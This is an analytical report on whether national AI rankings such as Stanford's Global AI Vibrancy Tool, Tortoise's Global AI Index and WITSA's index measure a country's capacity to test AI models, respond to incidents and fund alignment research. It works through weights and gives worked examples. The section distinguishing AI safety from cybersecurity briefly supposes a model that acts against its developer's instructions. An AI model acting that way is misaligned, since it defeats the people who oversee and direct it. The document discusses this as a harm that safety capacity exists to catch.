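# Do national AI rankings measure safety capacity?

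## How countries are ranked on AI, and what safety capacity means

National AI rankings compare how much artificial intelligence research countries produce, how much money their AI companies raise, how many skilled people and fast computers they have, or how they govern the technology. Universities, consultancies, news companies, trade associations and international organisations publish them, mostly every year. Nearly every ranking is a composite index, a single score made by scaling, weighting and combining many measurements. Each measurement, such as the number of AI patents a country's inventors obtain in a year, is called an indicator. Indicators on one theme form a pillar, and the share of the final score that an indicator or pillar accounts for is its weight.

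Composite indices of country performance predate AI indices. A 2006 review listed more than 160 of them, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual on the subject. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham called for an AI index in 2017, and Stanford University published the first edition of one that year, according to Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*.

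### Why governments and the press use rankings

According to the OECD, the main advantages of a composite index include that it is easier to read than many separate indicators, can track a country over time, and can put that country's performance at the centre of political debate. Supporters also value it for "garnering media interest and hence the attention of policy makers".

In July 2026 the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, released its Global AI Innovation Index, which scores 46 countries on 41 indicators. 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reported for the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that the United States came first with 78.44 points and China second with 60.49, and that the gap had narrowed from 22.02 points in 2023 to 17.95 in 2025. These figures give the impression of a race in which the leader's advantage is shrinking.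 The significance of the four-point change depends on which indicators the institute chose and how it weighted them, which is too much detail for a headline. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* is a similar story about Stanford's ranking.

Levy Yeyati argues in *Are we ready for AI?* (2025) that governments rely partly on these rankings when they allocate budgets and design strategies. The OECD warns that a composite score can hide a serious failing in one area behind good results elsewhere, and that policy can go wrong when an index leaves out whatever is hard to measure. Both warnings seem to apply to safety capacity. Nobody keeps a register of how well each government can test an AI model, as patent offices do for patents.

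### Building a composite index

The builder of a ranking begins by choosing indicators. The OECD advises builders to start from a definition of what they want to measure, not from the data that happen to exist. Few can follow this advice fully. In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, the method paper for Stanford's ranking, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI but dropped it because the surveys covered too few countries. That rule is reasonable for a world ranking, but it tends to exclude anything that only a handful of governments record, however important it is.

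Builders of rankings must also choose between totals, which favour large countries, and amounts per head. *The Global AI Index 2026, a Diagnostic of the AI Ecosystem Development* (2026), from WITSA, an international alliance of technology trade associations, uses per-head scores so that small economies can be compared fairly with large ones. Stanford's tool lets users switch between totals and per-head figures.

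Patents come in thousands and investment in billions of dollars, so the next step puts everything on one scale. A common method is min-max normalisation, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

normalised score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The result describes a country's position between two other countries, not an absolute level. If the leading country doubles its patents, the scores of countries in the middle fall even though nothing in those countries has changed. A single extreme value also squeezes the other scores together near the bottom of the scale.

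The builder of a ranking then sets the weights, using statistical models, opinion polls, or experts who each divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. The OECD regards weights as value judgements whichever method the builder picks. Even equal weights imply a judgement that every indicator is worth the same. They can also mislead, because averaging all indicators at once gives a theme with ten indicators more influence than a theme with two. For Stanford's tool, four senior members of the team set weights individually, and the median became the default. Fattorini and colleagues report that the group thought responsible AI relatively important but lowered its weight because the data covered some countries much better than others.

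Last comes the averaging. If x is a country's normalised score on an indicator and w is that indicator's weight, then

composite score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Many index builders apply weights twice, first to the indicators within each pillar and then to the pillars themselves. An indicator's share of the final score is then its share of the pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. For example, an indicator with a quarter of the weight in a pillar that makes up a tenth of the total accounts for 2.5 per cent of the final score.

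Suppose countries A and B belong to a larger ranking in which other countries have the lowest and highest values. Those values are 0 and 10,000 for patents, 0 and 50 billion dollars for investment, and 0 and 200 for the staff of a government body that tests AI models.

| Indicator | Weight | A: value | A: normalised | B: value | B: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 5 | 8,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 50 |
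| Private AI investment ($bn) | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25 | 50 |
| Government AI testers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 75 |
| **Composite score** | | | **64** | | **52.5** |

A scores (5 × 80 + 4 × 60 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 64, and B scores (5 × 50 + 4 × 50 + 1 × 75) / 10 = 52.5. A ranks higher even though it employs no testers. With equal weights, B leads by 58.3 to 46.7.

If B closes its testing body, its score falls by 7.5 points under the original weights. If B also raises its patents to 9,000, its score becomes 65 and it overtakes A. This happens because a weighted average lets a high score on one indicator offset a low score on another. The OECD calls this property compensability, and some other ways of combining scores restrict it.

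Real tables also have missing values. A builder can leave out the affected countries or estimate the values, which statisticians call imputation and which in practice happens before normalisation. Fattorini and colleagues fill each gap with the median across countries for that year. Suppose that A publishes no figure for its testers and that the median country has 40. By not publishing, A receives a normalised score of 20 instead of 0, and its total rises from 64 to 66.

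The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Donald Rubin called imputation "both seductive and dangerous", because it makes an incomplete table look complete. Most methods assume that whether a value is missing has nothing to do with what the value is, and the OECD notes that no statistical test can confirm this. That assumption is doubtful for safety capacity, since governments with little to report may well be the ones that do not report. WITSA at least flags every value it imputes.

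### Competitiveness, readiness and governance

National AI indices measure different things. Competitiveness indices rank countries by the size or strength of their AI research, industry and resources. Stanford, the British news company Tortoise Media and WITSA each publish one. Readiness indices measure how prepared a country is to adopt, use or govern AI. The consultancy Oxford Insights assesses whether a government could use AI in public services, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) assesses whether a whole economy could adopt AI and adapt to it. Governance indices rank countries by their rules, commitments and institutions for AI.

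Puerta Pereira divides the indices more coarsely, into development and adoption on one side and governance and responsibility on the other, and places Tortoise's index in both groups. The groups overlap, but the scores roughly follow the division. Levy Yeyati found a correlation of 0.88 between the Stanford and Tortoise scores and 0.93 between the Oxford Insights and IMF scores. The correlation between Stanford's scores and those of the Global Index on Responsible AI, a governance index, was −0.44. Across seven indices the average correlation was only 0.33, and China's best and worst ranks were 31 places apart. Some of this disagreement comes from different years and different sets of countries, as Levy Yeyati acknowledges, so the figures overstate how much the indices differ in concept.

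| Index | Publisher | Kind | Latest edition | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University | Competitiveness | November 2025 | 36 in the 2024 edition |
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media | Competitiveness | September 2024 | 83 |
| WITSA Global AI Index | WITSA | Competitiveness | September 2026 | 128 tracked, 103 or 105 scored |
| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | Readiness | 2023 | 174 |
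| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | Readiness | 2025 | 195 |
| AGILE Index, with the related Global Index for AI Safety | Chinese research team under Yi Zeng | Governance | 2025 | 40 (AGILE) |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance | Governance | 2026 | 138 in the first edition |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) | Governance | 2025 | 80 |

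Rankings change which countries and indicators they include from one edition to the next, so a country's rank can change even if the country does nothing. Tortoise expanded its index from 62 countries to 83 in a single update (Security Informed, 2024). CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* started with 30 countries. Stanford's latest release, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), extended the data through 2024 and streamlined the list of indicators. WITSA's announcement gives both 103 and 105 as the number of economies with a score.

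### The three parts of safety capacity

Safety capacity is a country's ability to find, prevent and respond to serious harm from AI systems. It consists of evaluation capacity, incident response and alignment research.

Evaluation capacity means the staff, computing power, expertise and access that a country needs to test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. In the United Kingdom, for example, staff at the government's AI Security Institute test advanced models, including for whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. Access matters as much as skill, because testers who can use only the public version of a model learn little about what the developer has not released.

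Incident response consists of the duties, bodies and procedures for reporting, investigating and containing AI failures. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, but such counts do not measure incident response, because a country with a good reporting system will log more incidents than a neighbour with none.

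Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, a university group might study how people can supervise a model on tasks too hard for them to check. An indicator that counts AI papers doesn't distinguish this group's papers from those on making the same model run faster, which is not alignment research.

A country can be strong in one of the three and weak in the others. It can have excellent researchers while its government has no right to inspect a model. A legal duty to report incidents achieves little if nobody in the office that receives the reports can investigate them.

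### Responsible AI, regulation and cybersecurity

Responsible AI is a broader label than AI safety, covering fairness, privacy, transparency and security as well as safety. The Global Index on Responsible AI defines it as AI that "respects and protects all human rights and upholds the principles of AI ethics". One of the 19 thematic areas in the index's first edition was safety, accuracy and reliability; others included gender equality, labour protection and linguistic diversity. A country could do well on most of these without being able to test an AI model, so a responsible-AI score and a safety-capacity score measure different things. In the press release for the 2026 edition, reproduced in the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the index's publishers complain that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem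 and neglect human harms.

AI regulation only partly overlaps with safety capacity. Much AI law concerns copyright, data protection or the labelling of synthetic images. A government can test models without a general AI statute, or pass a statute without hiring anyone to enforce it. Many of the texts that indices count are not binding. According to the same press release, 78 per cent of responsible-AI frameworks in the Global South are non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North.

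Cybersecurity protects computers and networks from attackers. AI safety also concerns harm from a system that no one has broken into, such as a model that gives a user dangerous help or acts against its developer's instructions. The two fields overlap when criminals try to steal a model or use one to hack. But "security" in an indicator list usually means cybersecurity. The 2024 edition of the Oxford Insights index had an indicator for cybersecurity, the IMF counts secure internet servers per million people, and WITSA describes security in terms of "cybersecurity and sovereignty frameworks".

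### Four questions for every index

Whether an index measures safety capacity is something a reader can check against its published indicators and weights. Four questions are enough.

1. Does any indicator record safety capacity? The title of a pillar does not settle this. A pillar on responsible AI may contain nothing except counts of conference papers, most of them perhaps on fairness or privacy.

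2. What share of the score does that indicator control? The answer comes from multiplying the weights through the pillars, as above. In the invented ranking the testers controlled 10 per cent, and that was too little to keep A from winning without any.

3. Does it record existence, activity or performance? An existence indicator shows that a country has a testing body. An activity indicator might count the models that the body tested last year, and a performance indicator might give the share of deliberately planted dangerous behaviours that its testers caught. The OECD draws a related line between inputs and outputs, and advises builders who want to measure performance to use outputs. Existence is the cheapest thing to record and the easiest to supply. One of the 12 metrics in the AI and Democratic Values Index, for example, is whether a country has an independent agency or mechanism for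 AI oversight.

4. Could a country raise its rank while its safety capacity fell? If no indicator records safety capacity, the answer is yes. If one does, the answer depends on the price. In the invented ranking B lost 7.5 points by closing its testing body, and 1,500 extra patents would have bought them back.

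## Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool is an interactive website that ranks 36 countries on artificial intelligence. The AI Index team at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) produces it, along with an annual report on the field. For the November 2024 edition, the team published the weight of every indicator, so anyone can calculate how much of a country's score depends on safety.

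Fattorini and colleagues define AI vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. They measure it with 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars, for each year from 2017 to 2023. Each indicator had to be relevant, significant, accurate, easy to update every year and available for many countries. Much of the data comes from outside suppliers, including the analytics company Quid (investment and social-media posts), LinkedIn (skills and hiring) and the research group Epoch AI (notable AI models). None of the data sets they list concerns a government's ability to test AI systems or to respond when they fail.

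### The eight pillars and their weights

Four senior members of the team set the default weights, which can run from 0 to 10. The pillar weights add up to 35, so a pillar with a weight of 10 accounts for 10/35, or 28.57 per cent, of the total.

| Pillar | Weight | Share of total | What its indicators count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.57% | Papers, citations, patents, AI models, open-source projects |
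| Economy | 8 | 22.86% | Investment, new companies, hiring, skills, migration of skilled workers |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.14% | Semiconductor exports, supercomputers, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.43% | National AI strategy, AI laws passed, mentions of AI in parliament |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.71% | Papers on responsible AI at six conferences |
| Education | 2 | 5.71% | AI degree programmes in English |
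| Public opinion | 2 | 5.71% | Amount and tone of social-media discussion of AI |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.86% | Balance between women and men among AI workers |

Research, the economy and infrastructure together account for 69 per cent of the total weight. Three of the 42 indicators have a weight of zero because too few countries had data.

These weights suit the tool's stated purpose fairly well. A country with many AI researchers, companies and supercomputers is plausibly a vibrant one, and Fattorini and colleagues do not present the total as a measure of safety. But the label "responsible AI" could easily lead a reader to think the ranking rewards countries for making AI safe.

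### What the responsible AI pillar contains

Each of the six indicators in this pillar is the number of papers on responsible AI that a country's researchers submitted to one conference. Four of the conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) are large and cover AI and machine learning generally. The other two, FAccT and AIES, cover the ethics and social effects of AI. NeurIPS has the highest weight and AIES the lowest. A country's laws don't affect its score in this pillar, and its regulators and testing bodies affect it only through any papers their staff write.

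These counts cover safety along with several other topics. Fattorini and colleagues list data governance, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and safety, and transparency, and none of the indicators separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a rough idea of the proportions, because it uses a keyword search to track accepted papers at the same six conferences. In 2025 the conferences accepted 1,521 papers on responsible AI. Security and safety was the largest of four subtopics, with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias (462), transparency and explainability (405), and privacy and data governance (248). Some papers count under more than one subtopic. At most 42 per cent of the papers therefore concerned safety, and that figure includes work on protecting AI systems from attackers.

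Alignment research is the only one of the three parts of safety capacity that the pillar reflects at all. An alignment paper at NeurIPS raises the count for its authors' country, just as a paper on privacy would. Evaluation capacity and incident response have no indicator in this pillar or in the other seven. The count is a crude measure even of alignment research. It ignores the quality of papers, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that the six conferences do not represent all research on responsible AI.

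Paper counts can also change sharply from year to year. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of responsible AI papers the six conferences accepted fell from 788 to 394 for the United States and rose from 322 to 812 for China. Suppose, for simplicity, that the tool pooled the six conferences and that the lowest country had no papers. The United States' pillar score would fall from 100 to 49, and China's would rise from 41 to 100. At the default weights, the United States would lose 2.9 points of its total score and China would gain 3.4. Neither country's ability to prevent harm from AI probably changed that much in a year.

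### How much each indicator controls

Responsible AI papers at NeurIPS have a weight of 10 out of 46 within their pillar, or 21.74 per cent. The pillar makes up 5.71 per cent of the total, so the papers make up about 1.2 per cent. The table compares this with some other indicators.

| Indicator | Share of pillar | Pillar's share of total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI laws passed | 38.46% | 11.43% | 4.4% |
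| Existence of a national AI strategy | 38.46% | 11.43% | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 21.62% | 17.14% | 3.7% |
| Private AI investment | 15.87% | 22.86% | 3.6% |
| Stars for AI projects on GitHub | 11.43% | 28.57% | 3.3% |
| Favourable social-media sentiment | 39.13% | 5.71% | 2.2% |
| Responsible AI papers at NeurIPS | 21.74% | 5.71% | 1.2% |
| Responsible AI papers at AIES | 13.04% | 5.71% | 0.7% |

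GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and its users give stars to projects much as people like posts on social media. Those stars carry more than half as much weight in the score as the whole responsible AI pillar. Internet speed probably counted for more in the 2023 ranking than the table suggests. The team had no figures for semiconductor exports that year, so that indicator's weight went to others. If the weight stayed within the infrastructure pillar, as the formula implies, internet speed accounted for about 5.1 per cent of the total, nearly as much as all six responsible AI indicators together.

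The strategy indicator gives a country 100 if it has a national AI strategy and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the strategy contains, so publishing a single document adds 4.4 points. To gain as much from the responsible AI pillar, a country with no papers would have to raise its pillar score to 77.

The legislation indicator counts AI-related bills that became law. It gives the same weight to a law that requires developers to report dangerous failures, one that funds a computing centre, and one that takes powers away from a regulator.

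Sentiment is the difference between positive and negative mentions of AI on social media, so widespread worry about AI lowers a country's score. Fattorini and colleagues reason that countries with a favourable public are better placed to use AI for national development. That is defensible in an index of vibrancy but odd from a safety perspective, because public anger after a serious AI accident would lower a country's score and a competent investigation of the accident would not raise it.

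### The United Kingdom's safety institute

In the 2023 ranking, the United States came first with 70.06 points, China second with 40.17 and the United Kingdom third with 27.21. Discussing the British result, Fattorini and colleagues mention that the country hosted the first international AI Safety Summit and was among the first to launch an AI safety institute. Neither fact affects the score, because no indicator covers summits or institutes.

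The tool also counts mentions of AI in parliamentary proceedings, an indicator worth up to 2.6 points. In 2023 the United Kingdom had more of these mentions than any other country in the tool. A debate in Parliament about the safety institute would have raised the count, even if the debate was about closing it. Closing the institute would not in itself have lowered the United Kingdom's score.

The tool also offers three sub-indices, each covering one aspect of a country's AI activity. None of them includes Responsible AI.

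| Sub-index | Number of indicators | Pillars they come from | Top three, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 15 | Research and development; infrastructure | United States, China, India |
| Economic Competitiveness | 9 | Economy | United States, China, Luxembourg |
| Policy, Governance, and Public Engagement | 6 | Policy and governance; public opinion | United States, United Kingdom, Belgium |

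The three sub-indices use 30 of the 39 indicators with a weight above zero. The other nine are the six counts of responsible AI papers, the two education indicators and the one on gender balance. The third sub-index, where a reader would naturally look for safety institutes, has no indicator for them. It covers the existence of a strategy, laws passed, parliamentary mentions and three measures of social-media discussion. At the default weights, the social-media measures make up a third of the score. The United Kingdom scored 60.21 on this sub-index, within three points of the United States.

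### Why the weight is low

Fattorini and colleagues attribute the low weight of the responsible AI pillar to its uneven coverage of countries and, in the appendix, to possible overlap with the research pillar.

The first reason is hard to reconcile with the paper's own coverage table, which lists all six responsible AI indicators as available for 100 per cent of countries in every year from 2020 to 2023. Many indicators with worse coverage have more influence on the score. The number of supercomputers, for instance, was available for 75 per cent of countries in 2023 and determines about 4.2 per cent of the total score. The number of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, was available for only 42 per cent of countries and determines 1.2 per cent of the score, about the same as responsible AI papers at NeurIPS.

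The two statements can be reconciled. A country whose researchers submit nothing to a conference is recorded as zero, not as missing, so the table shows complete coverage even though six leading conferences may be a poor sample of some countries' work. On this reading, the team was worried about how representative the data were. That is reasonable, but the same concern applies equally to other indicators. LinkedIn, for example, has far more users in some countries than in others, and Fattorini and colleagues advise caution with its figures. They also reduced the weights of the LinkedIn indicators, but the gender-balance indicator, which uses LinkedIn data for 69 per cent of countries, still accounts for 2.9 per cent of the total.

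The team has also made exceptions to its coverage rules for countries and indicators it considered important. A country normally needs data for at least 70 per cent of the indicators, averaged over three years. Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey fell short, but the team included them for their strategic importance. Russia had data for only 55 per cent of the indicators in 2023. The team also gave zero weight to three indicators with coverage of 33 to 39 per cent. Coverage for foundation models was barely higher, but the team kept a moderate weight for that indicator because of its importance. Limited coverage therefore need not rule out a safety indicator that the team regarded as important.

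The better reason not to give the responsible AI pillar a high weight is that it overlaps with the research pillar. A NeurIPS paper on fairness can count once in the research pillar, as a conference publication, and again in the responsible AI pillar, so a high weight would reward the same paper twice. But the overlap exists only because the responsible AI pillar measures research output. The number of staff at a government testing body, or the share of serious AI incidents that a regulator investigated, would hardly overlap with the research pillar.

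Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that the pillar's paper counts do not fully represent a country's performance on responsible AI, and that the pillar does not cover how far businesses put responsible AI into practice. They kept it partly to underline the importance of the subject and partly to encourage other researchers to develop better measures. Leaving it out would have made the ranking look even less concerned with responsible AI, so including it with a low weight was a sensible compromise. However, the pillar's name can give the impression that it measures responsible AI directly.

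### Changing the weights

Users can change the tool's default weights with sliders. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* page explains that the defaults reflect the team's own assessment and invites users who disagree to set their own. This is an advantage over rankings with fixed or secret weights, and it answers the complaint that four people at one university decided what matters.

Changing the weights doesn't help someone who wants to know about safety capacity. If a user raises the weight of the responsible AI pillar from 2 to 10 and keeps the others the same, the weights add up to 43 and the pillar accounts for 10/43 of the score, or 23 per cent, the same as research and development. Papers at NeurIPS then account for 5.1 per cent of the total, and papers at ICML and AAAI for 4.0 per cent each. On the published weights, these would be the three most influential indicators in the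 index. A country's score would not fall if it closed its testing body and abolished its incident-reporting rules.

The sliders also weight papers by conference rather than by topic, so a user can give more weight to NeurIPS and less to FAccT but can't count alignment papers and ignore papers on privacy. A user who set the other seven pillars to zero would get a ranking of countries by the number of responsible AI papers their researchers submitted.

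Most people who hear about the ranking never adjust its weights. In its November 2024 press release, Stanford HAI announced a top ten based on the default weights, and news reports of later results likewise give each country one score and one rank.

### The middle of the ranking

The 5.7 per cent can matter for countries below the top two, where scores were much closer together. In 2023, the United Kingdom in third place and Singapore in tenth were only about 9 points apart. The United States was about 30 points ahead of China, so no plausible change in responsible AI papers would have altered the first two places.

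| Rank, 2023 | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | United Kingdom | 27.21 |
| 4 | India | 25.54 |
| 5 | United Arab Emirates | 22.72 |
| 6 | France | 22.54 |
| 7 | South Korea | 20.48 |
| 9 | Japan | 18.47 |
| 10 | Singapore | 18.15 |

France was 0.18 points behind the United Arab Emirates and could have closed the gap by scoring 3.2 points higher on the responsible AI pillar, with every other score unchanged. Singapore needed 5.6 more points on the pillar to catch Japan. A country with Singapore's total and no responsible AI papers would have risen from tenth place to fifth if it had come first at all six conferences.

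So the pillar can move a country by several places, and a government that cares about its rank has some reason to pay attention to it. The cheapest way to raise its score would be to fund more conference papers. That might do some good, since part of the money would probably go to safety research, but hiring people to test AI models would not in itself raise the score.

Fattorini and colleagues advise against giving too much importance to ranks outside the top few, because slight changes in the weights can reorder countries with such close scores. The choice between totals and amounts per head affects the ranking even more. Per head, Luxembourg came first in 2023 with 46.84 points, Singapore second with 43.72 and the United States third with 27.29.

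### The 2025 release

Fattorini and colleagues shortened the list of indicators for the November 2025 release, and press accounts suggest the pillars may have changed too. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* lists research, talent, the economy, infrastructure, policy and governance, responsible AI and public opinion. Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up* also mentions talent and responsible AI. Neither mentions education or diversity, so a talent pillar may have replaced those two. However, Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China* still describes 42 indicators in eight areas, as in the 2024 edition. The responsible AI pillar appears to have survived, but its indicators and weight may differ from those in the 2024 edition, on which the percentages above are based.

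The scores changed considerably between the two editions.

| Rank | Data for 2023, published November 2024 | Data for 2024, published November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, 70.06 | United States, 78.60 |
| 2 | China, 40.17 | China, 36.95 |
| 3 | United Kingdom, 27.21 | India, 21.59 |
| 4 | India, 25.54 | South Korea, 17.24 |
| 5 | United Arab Emirates, 22.72 | United Kingdom, 16.64 |

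Outlook Business reported that India had risen from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024, and the United Kingdom from sixth to fifth. In the 2024 edition, however, India was fourth for 2023 and the United Kingdom was third. Stanford most likely recalculated the earlier years with the new list of indicators, new weights or revised data. Compared with the 2023 ranks originally published, India rose one place instead of four, and the United Kingdom fell two places instead of rising one.

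This is a larger change than most countries could achieve by policy in a year, and it resulted from how the index is built. A rise in the ranking is also weak evidence of better safety. None of the accounts of India's advance attributes it to better testing or oversight of AI. Outlook Business connects it with the growth of the Indian AI industry and with investment plans that Amazon and Microsoft announced at about the same time as the ranking.

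The gap between the United States and China grew from 29.9 points in the first edition to 41.7 in the second, although scores from different editions are not strictly comparable. By contrast, the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025 in the Chinese state institute's Global AI Innovation Index. According to Outlook Business, Stanford noted that the data may not capture the full scale of AI activity in China.

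In the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI promised to update the tool by the end of 2026, but in early December the November 2025 release was still the latest. Its figures describe 2024, so even a perfect safety indicator would have missed any safety capacity that governments built or dismantled in the two years since.

### The AI Index Report's fuller account

The same institute's annual report covers responsible AI much more broadly. The responsible AI chapter of the 2026 edition includes records of AI incidents, tests of model behavior, a company survey, developer transparency, and the spread of government safety institutes. Conference papers, which are the whole responsible AI pillar in the Vibrancy Tool's 2024 edition, take up three of the chapter's 45 pages.

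Stanford HAI is also much more cautious there, saying that "persistent gaps in measurement" limit the discussion. The standardised data needed to track progress over time in fairness, privacy and explainability do not exist. Developers rarely publish results on shared safety tests, although the institute notes that they do test their models internally. In a comparison of seven leading models, nearly all had published scores on common tests of ability, but most of the cells in the corresponding table for responsible AI were empty. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible AI tests.

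Much of this material would be difficult to put into a national ranking, because resistance to misuse is a property of a model and the companies in the survey reported their practices by region, with China left out. But the Vibrancy Tool already counts notable AI models by country, so it could assign their safety results to countries in the same way if developers published enough of them.

Some of the chapter's evidence is already at the country level. Stanford HAI takes national scores for privacy and fairness from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose results Levy Yeyati found to be roughly the reverse of the Vibrancy Tool's. The chapter's world map of AI safety institutes shows operational ones in the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel, and according to the text, India and France have also launched institutes. The Vibrancy Tool covers all seven countries.

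That map would be enough for a simple indicator. The team searched the web to find out which countries have a national AI strategy and recorded yes or no for each. It could do the same for safety institutes, and coverage would not be a problem because a country without an institute has a clear value of zero. If the team added such an indicator to the responsible AI pillar of the 2024 edition with the maximum weight of 10, it would account for 10/56 of 5.71 per cent, or about 1.0 per cent of the total score. In the policy and governance pillar, it would account for 10/36 of 11.43 per cent, or about 3.2 per cent. The United Kingdom led India by 1.7 points in 2023, so the choice of pillar could decide whether opening or closing an institute changed a country's rank.

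A yes-or-no indicator would still treat very different bodies as equal. Stanford HAI notes that the institutes do not all have the same goals, and that the United Kingdom and Israel emphasise security. The European Union's AI Office carries out evaluations and can also enforce the AI Act, and it serves 27 countries. The team would have to decide whether France and Germany should each get full credit for it or none.

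## The Tortoise, WITSA and IMF indices

Stanford's tool has a responsible AI pillar, but it accounts for only 5.71 per cent of the score. The Tortoise Media, WITSA and IMF indices have no such pillar. If they measure safety capacity at all, they do so under headings such as operating environment, policy, or regulation and ethics.

### Tortoise's Global AI Index

Tortoise wants to measure national strength in AI. In the launch announcement for the September 2024 edition, carried by SecurityInformed, the editor Alexi Mostrous said the index "shows who's winning in AI, who's losing, and why". The edition scores 83 countries on 122 indicators in three pillars: implementation (talent, infrastructure and the operating environment), innovation (research and development) and investment (government strategy and commercial activity).

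Tortoise's total score for each country combines two measures, scale and intensity. Scale is the country's absolute AI capacity, such as its total number of AI scientists. Intensity is capacity relative to the population or the economy, such as AI scientists per million people. ICTT's *Информационно-аналитическая справка по отчету «Глобальный индекс ИИ 2024»*, a Russian-language summary of the 2024 edition, lists the results of nine leading countries, including these six.

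| Country | Total | Scale | Intensity | Operating environment | Government strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 73 | 96 | 83 |
| China | 54 | 57 | 33 | 70 | 66 |
| Singapore | 32 | 16 | 100 | 55 | 59 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 24 | 49 | 90 | 65 |
| France | 28 | 23 | 47 | 70 | 59 |
| Israel | 26 | 14 | 74 | 47 | 35 |

Scale appears to count for far more than intensity. A formula that gives scale five times the weight of intensity and fixes the American total at 100 reproduces all nine totals to within two points. Singapore's total is therefore less than a third of the American one, even though its intensity is the highest in the world.

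Neither measure would suit evaluation capacity very well. Testing an advanced model takes a similar team in a country of 6 million people as in one of 300 million, so counting testers per head would overstate the capacity of small countries. A plain total would avoid that problem but would still not measure the testers' skill or their access to models.

### Rules, trust and public money in Tortoise's index

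Safety measures would most obviously belong in the operating environment category. According to Puerta Pereira, it measures AI in legislation, public trust in AI and the mobility of AI workers. More trust almost certainly raises a country's score, and more legislation seems to as well. Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy* reports that Italy came first in this category.

Raconteur also attributes China's lower total partly to a "restrictive operating environment", which would imply that strict rules lower a country's score. The figures offer little support for this, since China's score of 70 equals France's and is well above Singapore's and Israel's. Neither Raconteur nor Puerta Pereira explains whether a law that requires developers to report accidents counts for more than one that relaxes data protection.

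The category probably has little influence on the total. The United Kingdom was 43 points ahead of Israel on operating environment and 30 points ahead on government strategy, but only 4 points ahead overall. If all seven categories had equal weight, the gap would have been about 11 points.

Tortoise's government strategy score is mostly about money. Cesareo and White's *Global AI Index*, Tortoise's page for an earlier edition, defines it as the depth of a government's commitment to AI, judged from spending commitments and national strategies. Saudi Arabia came first on this score in 2024 because its public investments "significantly outrank those of the US and China", EnterpriseAM reported. It was 60th for talent and 42nd for research. Even so, it rose 17 places to 14th overall, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* (2024). A government that funds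 a testing body presumably gets credit for the spending, but promising the same sum to a data centre should count just as much.

Puerta Pereira condenses the 122 indicators into 16 measures. None of them concerns model testing or incident response, and alignment research can be counted only as part of the total number of AI papers. The summary could omit a single safety indicator, but one indicator out of 122 would, on average, account for less than 1 per cent of the score.

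The 2024 edition was the last under Tortoise's name alone. Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* credits the sixth edition to Tortoise and The Observer, a British newspaper that Tortoise had bought. Taiwan News reports that the index now covers 93 countries with 108 indicators, grouped into the same three pillars and seven categories. So the new publisher has not added a category for safety.

The number of indicators varies between editions. HIIT's *Finland is going up in the Global AI Index* reports that an earlier edition had 143, which Tortoise weighted after consulting experts. Scores can also change sharply. Singapore's total fell by 17.7 points between the 2023 and 2024 editions, but it stayed in third place. Over the same period, Russia's score for government strategy fell from 91.3 to 41, and its infrastructure score fell from 64.1 to 20. New indicators or a new scale are a more likely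 explanation than events in Russia. If such an index included a safety indicator, its definition would have to stay the same between editions before readers could treat a lower score as a warning.

### What WITSA counts as capability

WITSA's members are technology trade associations. Robert Janssen, its deputy chairman, says in WITSA's *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development* (2026) that the industry needed an instrument "the technology sector itself could stand behind". The index aims to assess whether an economy has the conditions for AI to produce lasting economic value. WITSA combines seven pillars (infrastructure, talent, entrepreneurship, use cases, data, policy and investments) into a score from 0 to 100, but chooses not to publish an overall ranking.

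In its executive summary, WITSA (2026) describes all seven pillars as capabilities. Capability here means being able to build, finance and use AI. No pillar is dedicated to the ability to notice that an AI system is dangerous or to stop it.

One of WITSA's principles is that its index should record what economies have built and ignore what they have only announced. This would suit a measure of safety capacity rather well, because it would count a laboratory with staff and computers but not a strategy that promises one. Tortoise, by contrast, gives credit for commitments.

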